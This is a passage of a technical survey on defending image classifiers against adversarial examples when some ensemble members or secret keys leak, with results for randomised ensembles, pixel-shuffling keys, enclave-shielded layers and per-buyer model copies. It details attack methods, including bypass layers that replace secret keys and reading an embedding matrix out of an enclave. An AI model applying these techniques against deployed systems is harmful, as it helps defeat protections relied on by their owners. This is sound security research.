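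2. Approximate the next member by a linear function near the current image, and find its nearest class boundary.
3. Add just enough movement towards that boundary to cross it, and scale the result back to the allowed size.
4. Keep the new change only if the system's expected accuracy hasn't gone up.
5. After the last member, start again from the new image, for a set number of rounds.

If the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find an allowed change that fools at least one of them, provided one exists. It may still miss the change that fools the most members. The table shows accuracy in percent under ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

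| Randomised ensemble | PGD on average loss | ARC | One adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, two ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 45.7 |
| BAT, two WideResNets, CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 48.7 | 51.9 |
| BAT, two ResNet-18s, ImageNet | 35.9 | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| DVERGE, three ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 14.9 | 45.7 |

Under ARC, every BAT pair was less accurate than its first network alone. More random restarts, the usual remedy for a weak attack, didn't expose this weakness. With ten restarts, the first pair's accuracy was 63.0%, slightly above the original 61.1%, because the restarts found a higher average loss, which was the wrong thing to maximise.

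The DVERGE result matters most for partial leaks. At 14.9% accuracy, a single change leaves on average more than 2.5 of the three members wrong, even though attacks on one DVERGE member rarely transfer to another. Low transfer means that an attacker with one member seldom finds a weakness the others share, but an attacker with all three can search for shared weaknesses directly. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD on one member, each of the other two stayed about 87% accurate. A random draw would then be right about 58% of the time, so keeping two members hidden raises accuracy by about 43 points here. The gain would probably be smaller against an attack built to transfer.

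### How much randomising can gain

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a random draw helps against an attacker who knows every member. Let ηᵢ be the share of inputs on which such an attacker can make member i wrong. For two members, let R be the share on which each can be fooled but no single change fools both. Drawing at random beats the better member if and only if

R > |η₁ − η₂|

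The best draw is then 50–50, and the risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − R). With η₁ = 0.5, η₂ = 0.6 and R = 0.3, the risk is 0.4. If R were only 0.05, the system should use the first member every time. An uneven split such as 80–20 is never the only best choice.

For n members, sorted from the lowest risk to the highest, no choice of probabilities can bring the risk below the smallest of

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, ηₙ/n

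This limit rules out the original BAT result without a new attack. BAT trains its second network in the ordinary way, so an attacker can fool it on essentially every input and η₂ is 1. The first network's risk was at least 0.58. The pair's risk therefore cannot be below 0.5, which means its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 50%, but the published figure was 55%.

An ensemble that answers with a randomly chosen member never does worse than its worst member, but averaging the members' logits does not guarantee this.

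Dbouk and Shanbhag then built a training method, BARRE, around these results. It trains each new member on attacks against the randomised ensemble so far and recalculates the probability of drawing each member as it goes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, accuracy under ARC was 48.7% for one adversarially trained network, 51.4% for a random draw from four trained independently, and 52.1% for four BARRE members. The theoretical limit for four members that are each as robust as the single network is about 87%. BARRE gained only 3.4 percentage points over the single network because most changes that fool one adversarially trained network fool the others too.

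A rival method, MRBoost, trains networks to have their outputs averaged. Four networks trained this way also reached 52.1%, but with four times the computation per query. Against a fully informed attacker, then, random selection mainly saves computation. It also needs members trained for the purpose. In one MRBoost ensemble of five, the best selection probability for the last member was zero.

### Holding back a pool of networks

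Random selection can help more when most of the members are secret. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) tested this case in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 small convolutional networks on the same images from different random starts, and gave the attacker full knowledge of one network. The system answered either with a network drawn at random from the pool, which could be the known one, or with a vote of the whole pool.

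Their main attack is Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for the smallest ℓ₂ change that gives a chosen wrong class a lead of at least κ. At κ = 0 it stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a pool of ten, whose members are about 84% accurate without an attack.

| κ | Average size of change | Known network | Random draw | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
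| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 81.6 | 87.3 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0 | 78.9 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0 | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 58.9 | 63.7 |

The excellent result in the first row is little evidence of robustness, because other networks will usually still classify correctly an image that has only just crossed one network's boundary. Someone trying to fool a hidden network would push the image further past the boundary. This worked, and a bigger pool didn't help much. At κ = 20, a vote of 50 networks was 63.0% accurate.

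Zhou and colleagues also tried a defence that needs fewer resources, adding a little random noise to the known network's weights before each answer. On CIFAR-10 it kept 69.7% accuracy at κ = 0, but only 8.9% at κ = 5 and 0.2% at κ = 10, so slightly altering the known weights evidently cannot replace using a different network.

Their PGD results are harder to trust. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 71.7% with a random draw and 84.8% with a vote, but it was still 43.5% on the known network alone. That network had no defence, so a proper attack at this budget should have brought its accuracy close to zero. The attack used ten steps towards a chosen class. If it couldn't reliably fool the network whose parameters were known, its failure on the hidden ones is very weak evidence about transfer.

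Later attacks suggest that this protection is much weaker at ordinary perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues reduced an ordinary three-member ensemble to 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, using only substitute models and 30 tries per image. Nasr and colleagues used many substitutes to fool a retrained file classifier nearly as often as a white-box attack did. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, plain PGD cut the accuracy of a random draw from three ordinary ResNet-18s from 92% to 2%. The attacker knew all three networks but did nothing special to handle the random draw. The attack worked because networks with the same architecture shared so many weaknesses that one image fooled them all.

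None of these experiments attacked Zhou and colleagues' own pools, so the comparison is indirect. Still, a company that keeps some networks secret shouldn't expect 70% or 80% accuracy against a thief who trains substitutes if the networks differ only in their random initialization. Even if attacks didn't transfer between networks, a thief with one network from a pool of ten would have that network answer one query in ten on average, and at least one of eight queries with probability 57%.

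Sharad and Karame (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, similarly found that randomly changing the input worked against black-box and grey-box attackers but could not stop one who knew the defence and all the parameters.

It also matters whether the attacker can reproduce the random choices. One early defence resized each image at random and padded it to a fixed size. When its inventors attacked a small set of fixed patterns, the defended model kept 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack on all the patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging over the full range of patterns, and found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its small set. A joint attack on a few known members can overfit in the same way. But an attacker can easily generate more resizing patterns, whereas they have to steal or imitate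 more hidden members, and a draw among members with secret keys is even harder to reproduce.

### A gap of 73 points

A randomised ensemble can also pass AutoAttack, the standard test, with almost no real robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* produced this result deliberately. It added a small image-cleaning front end to an already trained classifier, then trained only the front end for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end hardly changed the images, but it masked the gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an attack budget of 8/255, for classifiers that had been adversarially trained with a smaller budget of 2/255.

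| Attack | One model | Random draw from three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0 | 90.8 |
| Adaptive attack that ignores the front end | 15.2 | 18.2 |

Masking alone doesn't stop the gradient-free Square Attack, which more than halved the single model's accuracy but had almost no effect when members were drawn at random. The attack tries changes and keeps those that improve its score, and the score probably varied too much between draws for the comparison to be useful. Masking therefore defeated AutoAttack's gradient attacks, while randomness defeated Square Attack. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomised defence, but the warning is easy to miss, and the version recommended instead contains only gradient attacks.

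Because the front end barely alters an image, the adaptive attack can leave it out. The attacker computes the attack on the classifier behind the front end and submits the result to the complete system. This requires only the classifier's share of each member's parameters, so an attacker without the front ends could have reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 18%. An evaluator who had every parameter but relied on AutoAttack would have reported 90.8%.

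Any published accuracy for a partly leaked ensemble is therefore an upper limit, possibly a very loose one. Leaks make the problem worse than usual, since a hidden member might survive either because the attack does not transfer or because it never worked properly on the known members. To tell these apart, an evaluator should first attack each known member separately and check that the accuracy of an undefended one falls to about zero. This check would have exposed the weak PGD in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

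A second check is to raise the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image entirely, so the models should classify every image wrongly, yet the models with front ends still got some right. Accuracy should also never rise as the attacker learns more parameters, but it did under Abdelnabi and Fritz's joint attack. If the members contain a preprocessing step, the evaluator should also try the attack with that step removed.

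### Pools that change over time

Choosing members at random leaves the pool unchanged, so stolen parameters stay useful indefinitely. A moving target defence also renews the pool at intervals, whether or not anyone has detected a breach. MTDeep and Morphence brought this approach to image classifiers, and Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) adapted it to electricity networks in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*.

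Grid operators estimate the state of the network from sensor readings. An attacker who knows the grid's layout can falsify readings so that they still fit the physics, which gets them past the usual error checks. A neural network can learn to spot such readings, but a further small change can hide them from it. Chen and colleagues replaced that single network with a pool:

1. Train a base network, then make ten copies and change each weight at random by up to 10%.
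2. Retrain each copy on false readings of a different typical size.
3. Train some of the copies adversarially.
4. Let the copies vote, and replace them all at regular intervals.

Every copy votes on every input, so the randomness here comes from the training and renewal. In a simulated grid with 14 connection points, a pool with six adversarially trained copies caught 94.2% of the hidden attacks.

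The test attacks, however, came from the base network only. None of the ten copies had leaked (m = 0), but the attacker knew their common starting point. Chen and colleagues report that adversarial training and other fixed defences caught 0%, but the attacker had the current parameters of those defences. The comparison therefore shows mainly that outdated parameters help an attacker less than current ones. It doesn't show how the pool would perform if one of its copies leaked, or if an attacker trained substitute copies by the same recipe and attacked them jointly.

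The best results came from changing the grid as well. Devices on some power lines can adjust their reactance, an electrical property that affects how power flows, which also makes the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. On their own, small adjustments caught only 9% of attacks. Combined with a pool in which just one copy was adversarially trained, they caught over 99% and raised the cost of running the grid by 0.1%. Large adjustments also caught over 99% without a pool, but raised the cost by 1.6%.

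That combined defence took about 26 minutes to prepare, and Chen and colleagues expect changes every few hours to be enough. If the operator renews the pool every six hours, someone who copies it at a random moment has current parameters for three hours on average. After that, the attacker can still use the stolen copies as substitutes for the current pool, and these may work well if each new pool starts from the same base network. An intruder who keeps access to the server can copy every new pool, so renewal limits the damage only from a one-time theft.

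## Keeping part of every member secret

A defender can renew the pool so that stolen parameters go out of date, or keep part of each θᵢ secret so that they are incomplete from the start. A thief who copies the rest may then be unable to compute a useful gradient. The secret can be a short key used to scramble the input, or a few layers that run inside protected hardware. In either case, a thief can succeed without recovering the secret by finding a good enough substitute for it.

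### Keys that shuffle pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) introduced the idea of training a classifier on inputs scrambled with a secret key. Shuffling all the pixels of an image destroys most of what a network needs to recognise it, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 65.16% when *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested this version. That paper shuffles within small blocks instead:

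1. Cut the image into blocks of M × M pixels.
2. List the 3M² colour values in each block.
3. Rearrange every list in the same order, which the key determines.
4. Put the blocks back in their original places.

The owner trains the network on shuffled images and shuffles each incoming image before classifying it. With M = 4, accuracy on clean images was 91.84%, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network.

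The three-input classifier from earlier has the score 2a − b + 3c − 0.6. Suppose the key changes the order of its inputs to b, c, a. The trained model then stores the weights as −1, 3, 2. A thief without the key assumes that these weights belong to a, b and c, and so moves a up and b and c down by ε to lower the score. The true score changes by ε(2 + 1 − 3) = 0, whereas the same attack with the key would lower it by 6ε.

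### Four members, four keys

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya applied this to an ensemble in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They fine-tuned four copies of a public vision transformer on CIFAR-10, each on images shuffled with a different key. The blocks were 16 × 16 pixels, the same size as the transformer's image patches. For each query, the system averages the outputs of three or four members chosen at random.

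They then gave the attacker some of the keys and ran APGD-ce, one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, with a budget of 8/255.

| Leaked keys | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.22 |
| 1 | 95.65 |
| 2 | 27.86 |
| 4 | 0.26 |

Counting explains most of the drop in accuracy from one leaked key to two. Suppose the attack fools every member whose key has leaked and no others, and the system uses three or four members equally often. With one leaked key, the fooled member is always outnumbered. With two, half of the possible groups of three give a wrong answer because they contain both fooled members. When all four members answer, the result is a tie, which the attacker can win by making the fooled members more confident than the others. The system is then right a quarter of the time, close to the measured 27.86%.

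So the ensemble tolerates one leaked key out of four. As with whole members, storing the keys separately makes a larger leak less likely. If each server has a 10% risk of leaking, the chance that at least two keys leak is 5.2% with four independent servers and 10% with one.

Iijima and colleagues didn't test three leaked keys. The counting argument predicts near-zero accuracy with three leaked keys, because the fooled members would be a majority in every draw. A much higher accuracy would mean that the argument is wrong and the last secret key still has some value. Iijima and colleagues also give only one figure for two leaked keys, although there are six possible pairs.

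### What 98% measures

With no keys leaked, accuracy under attack (98.22%) was almost the same as on clean images (98.20%). The two other gradient attacks in AutoAttack also had no effect. A robust classifier normally loses some accuracy under a competent attack, so the lack of any loss suggests that the attack had no useful direction to follow. Random noise does about as little damage. In *Pelta*, random changes lowered the accuracy of a different two-member CIFAR-10 ensemble from 99.3% to 98.9%.

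Square Attack, which needs no gradients, supports this reading. It queries the live system, and the system applies the keys itself.

| System | Clean images (%) | APGD-ce (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 |
| Four, always averaged | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 |
| Four, three or four drawn at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |

Many adversarial examples therefore exist within the budget, and an attacker can find them without any key. *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) describes an earlier design in which members with different keys and block sizes vote. Attacks on it succeeded less than 9% of the time. But Square Attack almost completely defeated the fixed ensemble of transformers, so Iijima and colleagues rely on the random draw to stop it.

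The draw adds little uncertainty because four members form only four groups of three and one group of four. If the groups of three are equally likely, the average answer over many draws equals the answer of the fixed ensemble. An attacker who receives probabilities can submit each trial image several times, average the results and in effect run Square Attack on the fixed ensemble, which the attack reduced to 1.54% accuracy. Some draws might still classify the resulting image correctly, but noisy scores probably account for much of the 76.50% accuracy, as they did for the ensemble with image-cleaning front ends.

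Iijima and colleagues also compared their system with the models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Under the full AutoAttack, their system scored 76.29%, while the best listed CIFAR-10 model scored 71.07%. However, that model was tested against an attacker who knew everything about it. The keyed ensemble's equivalent score is 0.26%, measured with all four keys leaked.

### Attacks that do without the key

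Guessing a key at random is hopeless because, with M = 4, the 48 colour values in a block have about 10⁶¹ possible orders. But an attacker who has the network's weights can tell when a guess improves, because the network classifies more images correctly. The 2020 block-wise paper tested a search that swaps two entries of a guessed key and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. The search led to a 77.76% attack success rate against a simpler transformation, which inverts half of the colour values in each block. Against shuffling, the search led to a 3.70% success rate, and attacks using substitute models trained with the attacker's own key reached 5.07%.

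Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, replaced the search for the key with ordinary training. Their parametric bypass approximation (PBA) assumes that the attacker has the weights θ and the training data but not the key:

1. Put a small new layer h in front of the stolen network, where the shuffle would be.
2. Keep θ fixed, and train only h until the network classifies ordinary images correctly.
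3. Run PGD through h and the network together.
4. Submit the result to the real system, which applies the true key.

In symbols, step 2 finds the parameters ψ of h that minimise the average of L(f(h(x; ψ); θ), y) over the training data.

Against shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks, h was a single linear layer. PBA cut a network's accuracy from 97% on clean images to 0% at a budget of 8/255. Rusu and colleagues also proposed a harder secret, LINAC, which fits a small network to each image from a secret random starting point and passes that network's internal values to the classifier. The table gives the accuracy of both defences on CIFAR-10, counting an image as correct only if every attack of that kind failed on it.

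| Attacker uses | Block shuffling (%) | LINAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 60.65 | 81.91 |
| A network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes | 30.61 | 54.97 |
| A network adversarially trained for ℓ₂ changes | 21.17 | 39.20 |
| The stolen weights and a bypass layer | 0.00 | 35.32 |

The attacks in the first three rows require nothing from the defender. Adversarially trained networks were much better substitutes than ordinary ones. They were also better than ten LINAC networks that Rusu and colleagues trained with their own keys; attacks using those ten left 75.64% accuracy. An evaluator who tried only guessed keys would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

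The ensemble of keyed transformers looks especially exposed to PBA. A vision transformer begins by multiplying each flattened patch b by a matrix E. If P is the shuffle, a keyed member computes

E(Pb) = (EP)b

so it is exactly an ordinary transformer whose first matrix is EP. The key hides only the order of that matrix's 768 columns. A linear bypass layer for 16 × 16 blocks has 768², or about 590,000, weights, which is small by the standards of these networks. A thief with all four members could train a bypass for each and then run a joint attack, so four keys should take about four times as much work as one. If the bypasses were accurate, the thief would be close to the position of someone with all four keys. Iijima and colleagues' tests did not include this attack.

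By then, Kiya had co-written *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), which concedes that adaptive attacks can get around the earlier keyed defence and proposes hiding more of the model. The researchers fine-tuned only the first and last layers of a public ImageNet network, once for each of five keys, and kept those layers secret along with the keys. Accuracy on clean images fell from 80.15% to 71.55%. Accuracy was 64.74% under attacks crafted on the public network and 70.05% under attacks crafted on a copy fine-tuned with a guessed key.

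The second attacker knew more but did less damage, so that attack was evidently not the best available. The success rate rose from 8.46% when the attacker trained one set of substitute layers to 14.77% with five, with no sign of levelling off. MaungMaung and colleagues call for further tests with adaptive attacks. Adversarially trained substitutes, which worked best for Rusu and colleagues, would be an obvious choice.

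### Hiding the first layers in hardware

A secret part can also be a piece of the network. In *Pelta*, Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023) consider federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each holds a copy. A dishonest participant can compute an attack on the local copy and use it against everyone else's. Many devices have an enclave, a protected area of the processor designed so that even the device's owner can't read its contents. But the enclaves in phones and similar devices may have only 30 megabytes of memory, too little to hold a large transformer, which can exceed 500 megabytes.

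Pelta therefore puts only the first layers in the enclave. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ · δ

where δ is the gradient at the output of the hidden layers and J₁ describes how that output responds to the input. The attacker can read δ but not J₁. Hiding a middle layer would not work here, because the device needs correct gradients for training on both sides of it and keeps them in readable memory.

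The enclave holds the weights, inputs, outputs and gradients of the layers hidden from the attacker. In a vision transformer, these layers cut the image into patches, multiply the patches by the embedding matrix E and add position information. In a CNN, they are the first convolution and the step after it. The layers in the enclave make up about 1% or less of the transformer's parameters and less than 0.01% of the CNN's.

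Queyrut and colleagues tested an ensemble that picks one of these two members at random for each image. The attacker used SAGA, which blends gradients from transformers and CNNs, and replaced each missing J₁ with a randomly chosen enlargement of δ to image size. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Shielded | Transformer | CNN | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.1 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
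| Transformer | 99.2 | 0.3 | 49.7 |
| CNN | 14.1 | 78.9 | 46.4 |
| Both | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |

Shielding one member makes the other easier to fool, because the attacker no longer has to compromise between them. The ensemble is then right only when it happens to draw the shielded member. An owner with enough enclave memory for only one member would gain about 20 points, compared with more than 70 from shielding both.

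With both members shielded, accuracy was again about the same as under random noise. The attacker only guessed J₁ and did not try to learn it, but the guess was sometimes good enough. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), an extended version of the work, APGD reduced the accuracy of three shielded CNNs on CIFAR-10 to between 57% and 60%, while shielded transformers kept about 90%. A convolution preserves the layout of the image, so enlarging δ still puts the changes in roughly the right places.

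A stronger attacker could train a replacement for the secret layers, as in PBA, or copy them from the public model a member is based on. Queyrut and colleagues left both attacks to future work, but noted that owners can prevent the copying by training their own first layers.

The transformer may have a more basic weakness. The layers outside the enclave need the enclave's output z to continue, and z = Eb + p for each patch b, where p is the position information. If the device's owner can read z, subtracting the outputs for two chosen patches in the same position removes p and leaves E times the difference between the patches. One black image and four others, with a single bright colour value in each of their 196 patches, would be enough to read off all 768 columns of E. PGD works without p, although Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding two learned steps leaves the attacker uncertain.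 The enclave would have to hide z as well, which means running the next layer inside it, and so on.

A shuffling key kept in an enclave on the attacker's own device would have the same problem. If the shuffled image leaves the enclave, the attacker can work out the order from one carefully chosen image, because all its blocks are shuffled in the same order.

### Shielding only some of the layers

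Most work on partial shielding aims to stop people from copying a model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tests five approaches, which hide the first layers, the last layers, randomly chosen middle layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear steps with the remaining weights disguised. The attacker builds a model from the exposed weights, fills in the missing parts from a public pre-trained model, and trains the result on a few of the victim model's outputs.

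With partial shields, the copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, compared with 4.24 times with no shield. The partial shields thus removed only about 10% to 15% of the advantage that exposed weights gave the attacker. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to owners training a whole model before choosing what to hide, by which time private information has spread through all the layers. The right amount to hide also varied between models and datasets, so an owner can't rely on one fixed setting.

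A model built around a member's own weights is likely to be a better substitute than one trained from scratch. However, accuracy on ordinary images does not measure how well attacks transfer, as DeepSteal's attacks on traffic-sign networks showed.

Zhang and colleagues propose reversing the order with TEESlice, which starts from a public model, leaves it outside the enclave, and trains small private additions that stay inside. This prevented copying about as well as shielding the entire model, with a tenth of the computation. It may do much less against adversarial examples, since the attacker still has the whole public part. Seip and Hein's altered product pictures often worked on fine-tuned models when the attacker had only the public base.

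Disguising the exposed weights takes fewer resources than hiding them, and a common way to do it is to shuffle them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks a scheme that shuffles weights and adds a mask. The attack estimates the mask from the exposed weights, removes it, and matches the result to the public model the owner started from. It needs no queries or training data. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a general attack on this family of disguises for language models and proposes two additions to block it.

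The keyed transformers were also fine-tuned from a public model. If fine-tuning mainly rearranged the columns of the first matrix to undo the shuffle, a thief might find each key by matching those columns to the public model's columns, without having to train a bypass layer.

### When a secret is worth relying on

Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this to classifiers, allowing a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that hiding a design can make flaws harder to find, but argues that secrecy tends to weaken systems in the long run.

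A shuffling key is small. Replacing it requires retraining, and MaungMaung and colleagues retrained two layers of each member in one pass through the training data. The third condition is harder to meet. *SpanKey* (2026), which uses a secret matrix to control who can use a network, has to assume a limit on queries because unlimited queries could reveal information about the matrix.

A classifier may be vulnerable even if nobody can extract its key. Square Attack works without the key, and PBA learns only a layer that performs the same function. The key must therefore also be necessary for an attack to succeed. In good encryption, a nearly correct key is as useless as a random one, but an image classifier can keep some of its accuracy with a wrong key. When Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 wrong keys on LINAC, its accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% with the best of them, compared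 with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

Google's keyed version of Magika comes closer to the cryptographic ideal because its encryption step mixes bytes together instead of only moving them. This probably wouldn't work for photographs, since two almost identical pictures would become completely different inputs to the network. Shuffling keeps similar pictures similar, which allows the network to learn but also preserves small adversarial changes.

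One attack's failure is weak evidence that attackers cannot succeed without the secret parameters. TraintoDefend, a defence against recovering a network's parameters from its outputs, cut an existing attack's recovery rate in the protected layer to 0%. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) changed how the attack groups its measurements and achieved 100% recovery across six networks.

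The strongest argument for a secret is that it can be added to members that are already robust. If the secret leaks, accuracy falls to 0.26% for the keyed transformers and 27.2% for the ensemble in *Pelta*, because neither has another defence. Adversarially trained members would keep most of their robustness after the same leak, and a key or an enclave could still slow an attacker who doesn't know the secret. The owner would have to train the members on shuffled images from the start, then report accuracy with and without the secret.

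## Giving different users different models

Keys and enclaves are harder to protect when the attacker is also a customer. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao et al., 2019) describes a firm that uses the same image classifier in bank-vault cameras and cheap home cameras. An attacker who cannot experiment on the vault's camera buys a home one, finds an adversarial example for it and uses that example against the bank. If the cameras contain different networks, the attack works only when the example transfers to the bank's network.

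Suppose a company has n models and gives each user one of them at random. If the models are equally common and an attacker knows and fools m of them, the attack fools this share of users:

(m + (n − m)t)/n

where t is again the probability that the attack fools a hidden model. The formula is the same as for an ensemble that draws one member per query, but here the draw happens only once, so an attacker can't resubmit an image until a weaker model answers. The attacker can buy more copies instead. With eight models, eight purchases yield 5.25 different ones on average, and collecting all eight takes about 22.

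### Training networks to fail separately

Abdelnabi and Fritz train a set of networks jointly so that attacks on one don't work on the others. Let Lᵢ be network i's loss and gᵢ the gradient of that loss with respect to the image x. Besides the usual classification loss, the training objective has three terms:

- **Gradient angle:** Σ cos(gᵢ, gⱼ), over all pairs of networks.
- **Transfer along the gradient:** Σ max(Lᵢ(x + ε₁gⱼ, y) − Lᵢ(x, y), 0), over all i and all j other than i.
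- **Transfer along the signs:** the same sum with ε₂ · tanh(gⱼ) in place of ε₁gⱼ.

The transfer terms penalise any rise in network i's loss when the image moves along network j's gradient. The last term imitates ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the signs of the gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the term uses tanh instead, although tanh is close to the sign only for gradient values well above 1 in magnitude. Abdelnabi and Fritz set ε₁ to 6 and ε₂ to 0.031, and gave each of the three terms half the weight of the classification loss.

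DVERGE also trains each network to resist attacks on the others, but it treats those attacks as fixed training images. Here, training also updates network j, so its gradient can change until attacks that follow it no longer harm network i.

Most of the robustness came from the transfer terms. When three networks were trained with the angle term but without the transfer terms, each was only 21% accurate under seven-step PGD attacks on the others. Accuracy had reached 30–40% in the first few epochs, then fell even though the angles kept improving. Training with the transfer terms alone gave 85.9%. The best result, 96.2%, came from using all the terms for about eight epochs and then dropping the angle term. Dissimilar gradients therefore seem to be a useful starting point but a poor final goal, as *TRS* also found.

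Joint training gets harder as the set grows, because the number of ordered pairs rises from 12 with four networks to 56 with eight. Training five networks on every pair at once lowered accuracy on clean images to 91.3% and accuracy under transferred attacks to 87.9%. Using three randomly chosen networks in each training step raised these figures to 93.7% and 95.1%. Adding a fifth network to four already trained ones gave only 90.5% and 88.7%, so a company can't easily extend a set it has already sold.

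### From one known network to four

In the four-network test, joint attacks almost always fooled the known networks but rarely fooled the hidden ones. The next table gives the averages and estimates how the same networks would perform in a majority vote. The estimate assumes that all wrong answers are the same class, that hidden networks fail independently, and that ties are broken by a coin toss.

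| Known networks | Average hidden network (%) | Average over all four (%) | Estimated vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8 | 69.6 | 89 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 45 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 24.4 | 0 |
| 4 | – | 0.1 | 0 |

(The rows for two and three known networks average the three pairs and two triples that Abdelnabi and Fritz list, out of six and four.)

The average accuracy over all four networks falls almost in a straight line as more of them become known, because nearly all the damage is to users who have a known network. With one known network, the average is 69.6% because a quarter of users have a classifier that is always wrong and the rest have one that is about 93% accurate.

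These averages apply when each user gets a single network, not when the ensemble combines its networks' answers. A vote would protect everyone fairly well after one leak but nobody after three, whereas separate deployment still protects a quarter of users after three. If the answers were combined, an attacker would also push the known networks further towards a wrong answer, because their answers would count towards the result.

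The hidden networks' scores look too good. Four networks trained this way are 94.0% accurate on clean images, but hidden ones reached 98.4% under attack, so the attack apparently helped them. (Abdelnabi and Fritz might have scored only images that the networks already classified correctly, but a weak attack that barely changed the images left accuracy at 93.1%, close to the clean figure.)

Label leaking is a likely explanation for why hidden networks did better as the attacker learnt more. PGD uses the correct label to compute its change to the input, so the change contains information about that label. The networks were trained on many such changes paired with the correct labels, and may have learnt to infer the label from the change. A joint attack on three networks would then contain more of this information than an attack on one.

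If the hidden networks learned to treat adversarial changes as clues to the correct label, an attacker could plant a false clue. Given a picture of a cat, the attacker would compute the change that makes a known network less likely to classify it as a dog. During training, changes of that kind appeared only on pictures of dogs, so the hidden networks might classify the cat as a dog. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test this attack.

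### Larger sets and stronger attacks

Abdelnabi and Fritz also attacked one network at a time with methods that usually transfer well. The table gives the hidden networks' average accuracy in percent. The momentum attack takes 20 steps. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD is a variant that also penalises the sum of the changes. Both had to fool the known network by a wide margin and had no fixed budget.

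| Set | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Momentum | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 networks | 94.1 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 89.5 | 80.8 |
| 4 networks | 94.0 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 84.3 | 78.4 |
| 5 networks | 93.7 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| 6 networks | 93.5 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| 7 networks | 93.8 | 91.1 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| 8 networks | 93.5 | 89.9 | 83.7 | 79.1 | 82.8 |
| 3 adversarially trained | 85.2 | 59.0 | 34.4 | 8.3 | 13.2 |

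Protection against the momentum attack fell by 12.5 points as the set grew from three to eight networks. A larger set also means that fewer users have the known network, and from six networks on, the two effects cancelled out. The average over the whole set, including the known network, was 73.8% with six networks and 73.2% with seven or eight. Under ordinary PGD, this average still rose slightly, from 76.9% to 78.7%.

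The adversarially trained set did worse partly because these attacks made large changes to the images. The momentum attack's 20 steps of 0.0031 can add up to 0.062, twice the usual budget, and its formula doesn't limit the total change. Against changes that large, a different network evidently helps more than a robust one. At a PGD budget of 0.117, about 30/255, average accuracy over the whole set was 45.9% with five networks and 43.0% with seven. If the known network is always wrong, the hidden ones averaged about 57% and 50%.

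The tests don't include an attacker who trains substitute models with the defender's own method. That attack worked well against DVERGE and would be worth trying here.

### Copies without retraining

Eight models are too few for a product with thousands of buyers, but training one for each would be expensive. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a separate model for each bank and perhaps several dozen families of models for the mass market. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, avoid the training. They keep one original model M and add a different secret component Rᵢ to each buyer's copy:

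Mᵢ(x) = [M(x) + Rᵢ(x)] / ‖M(x) + Rᵢ(x)‖₁

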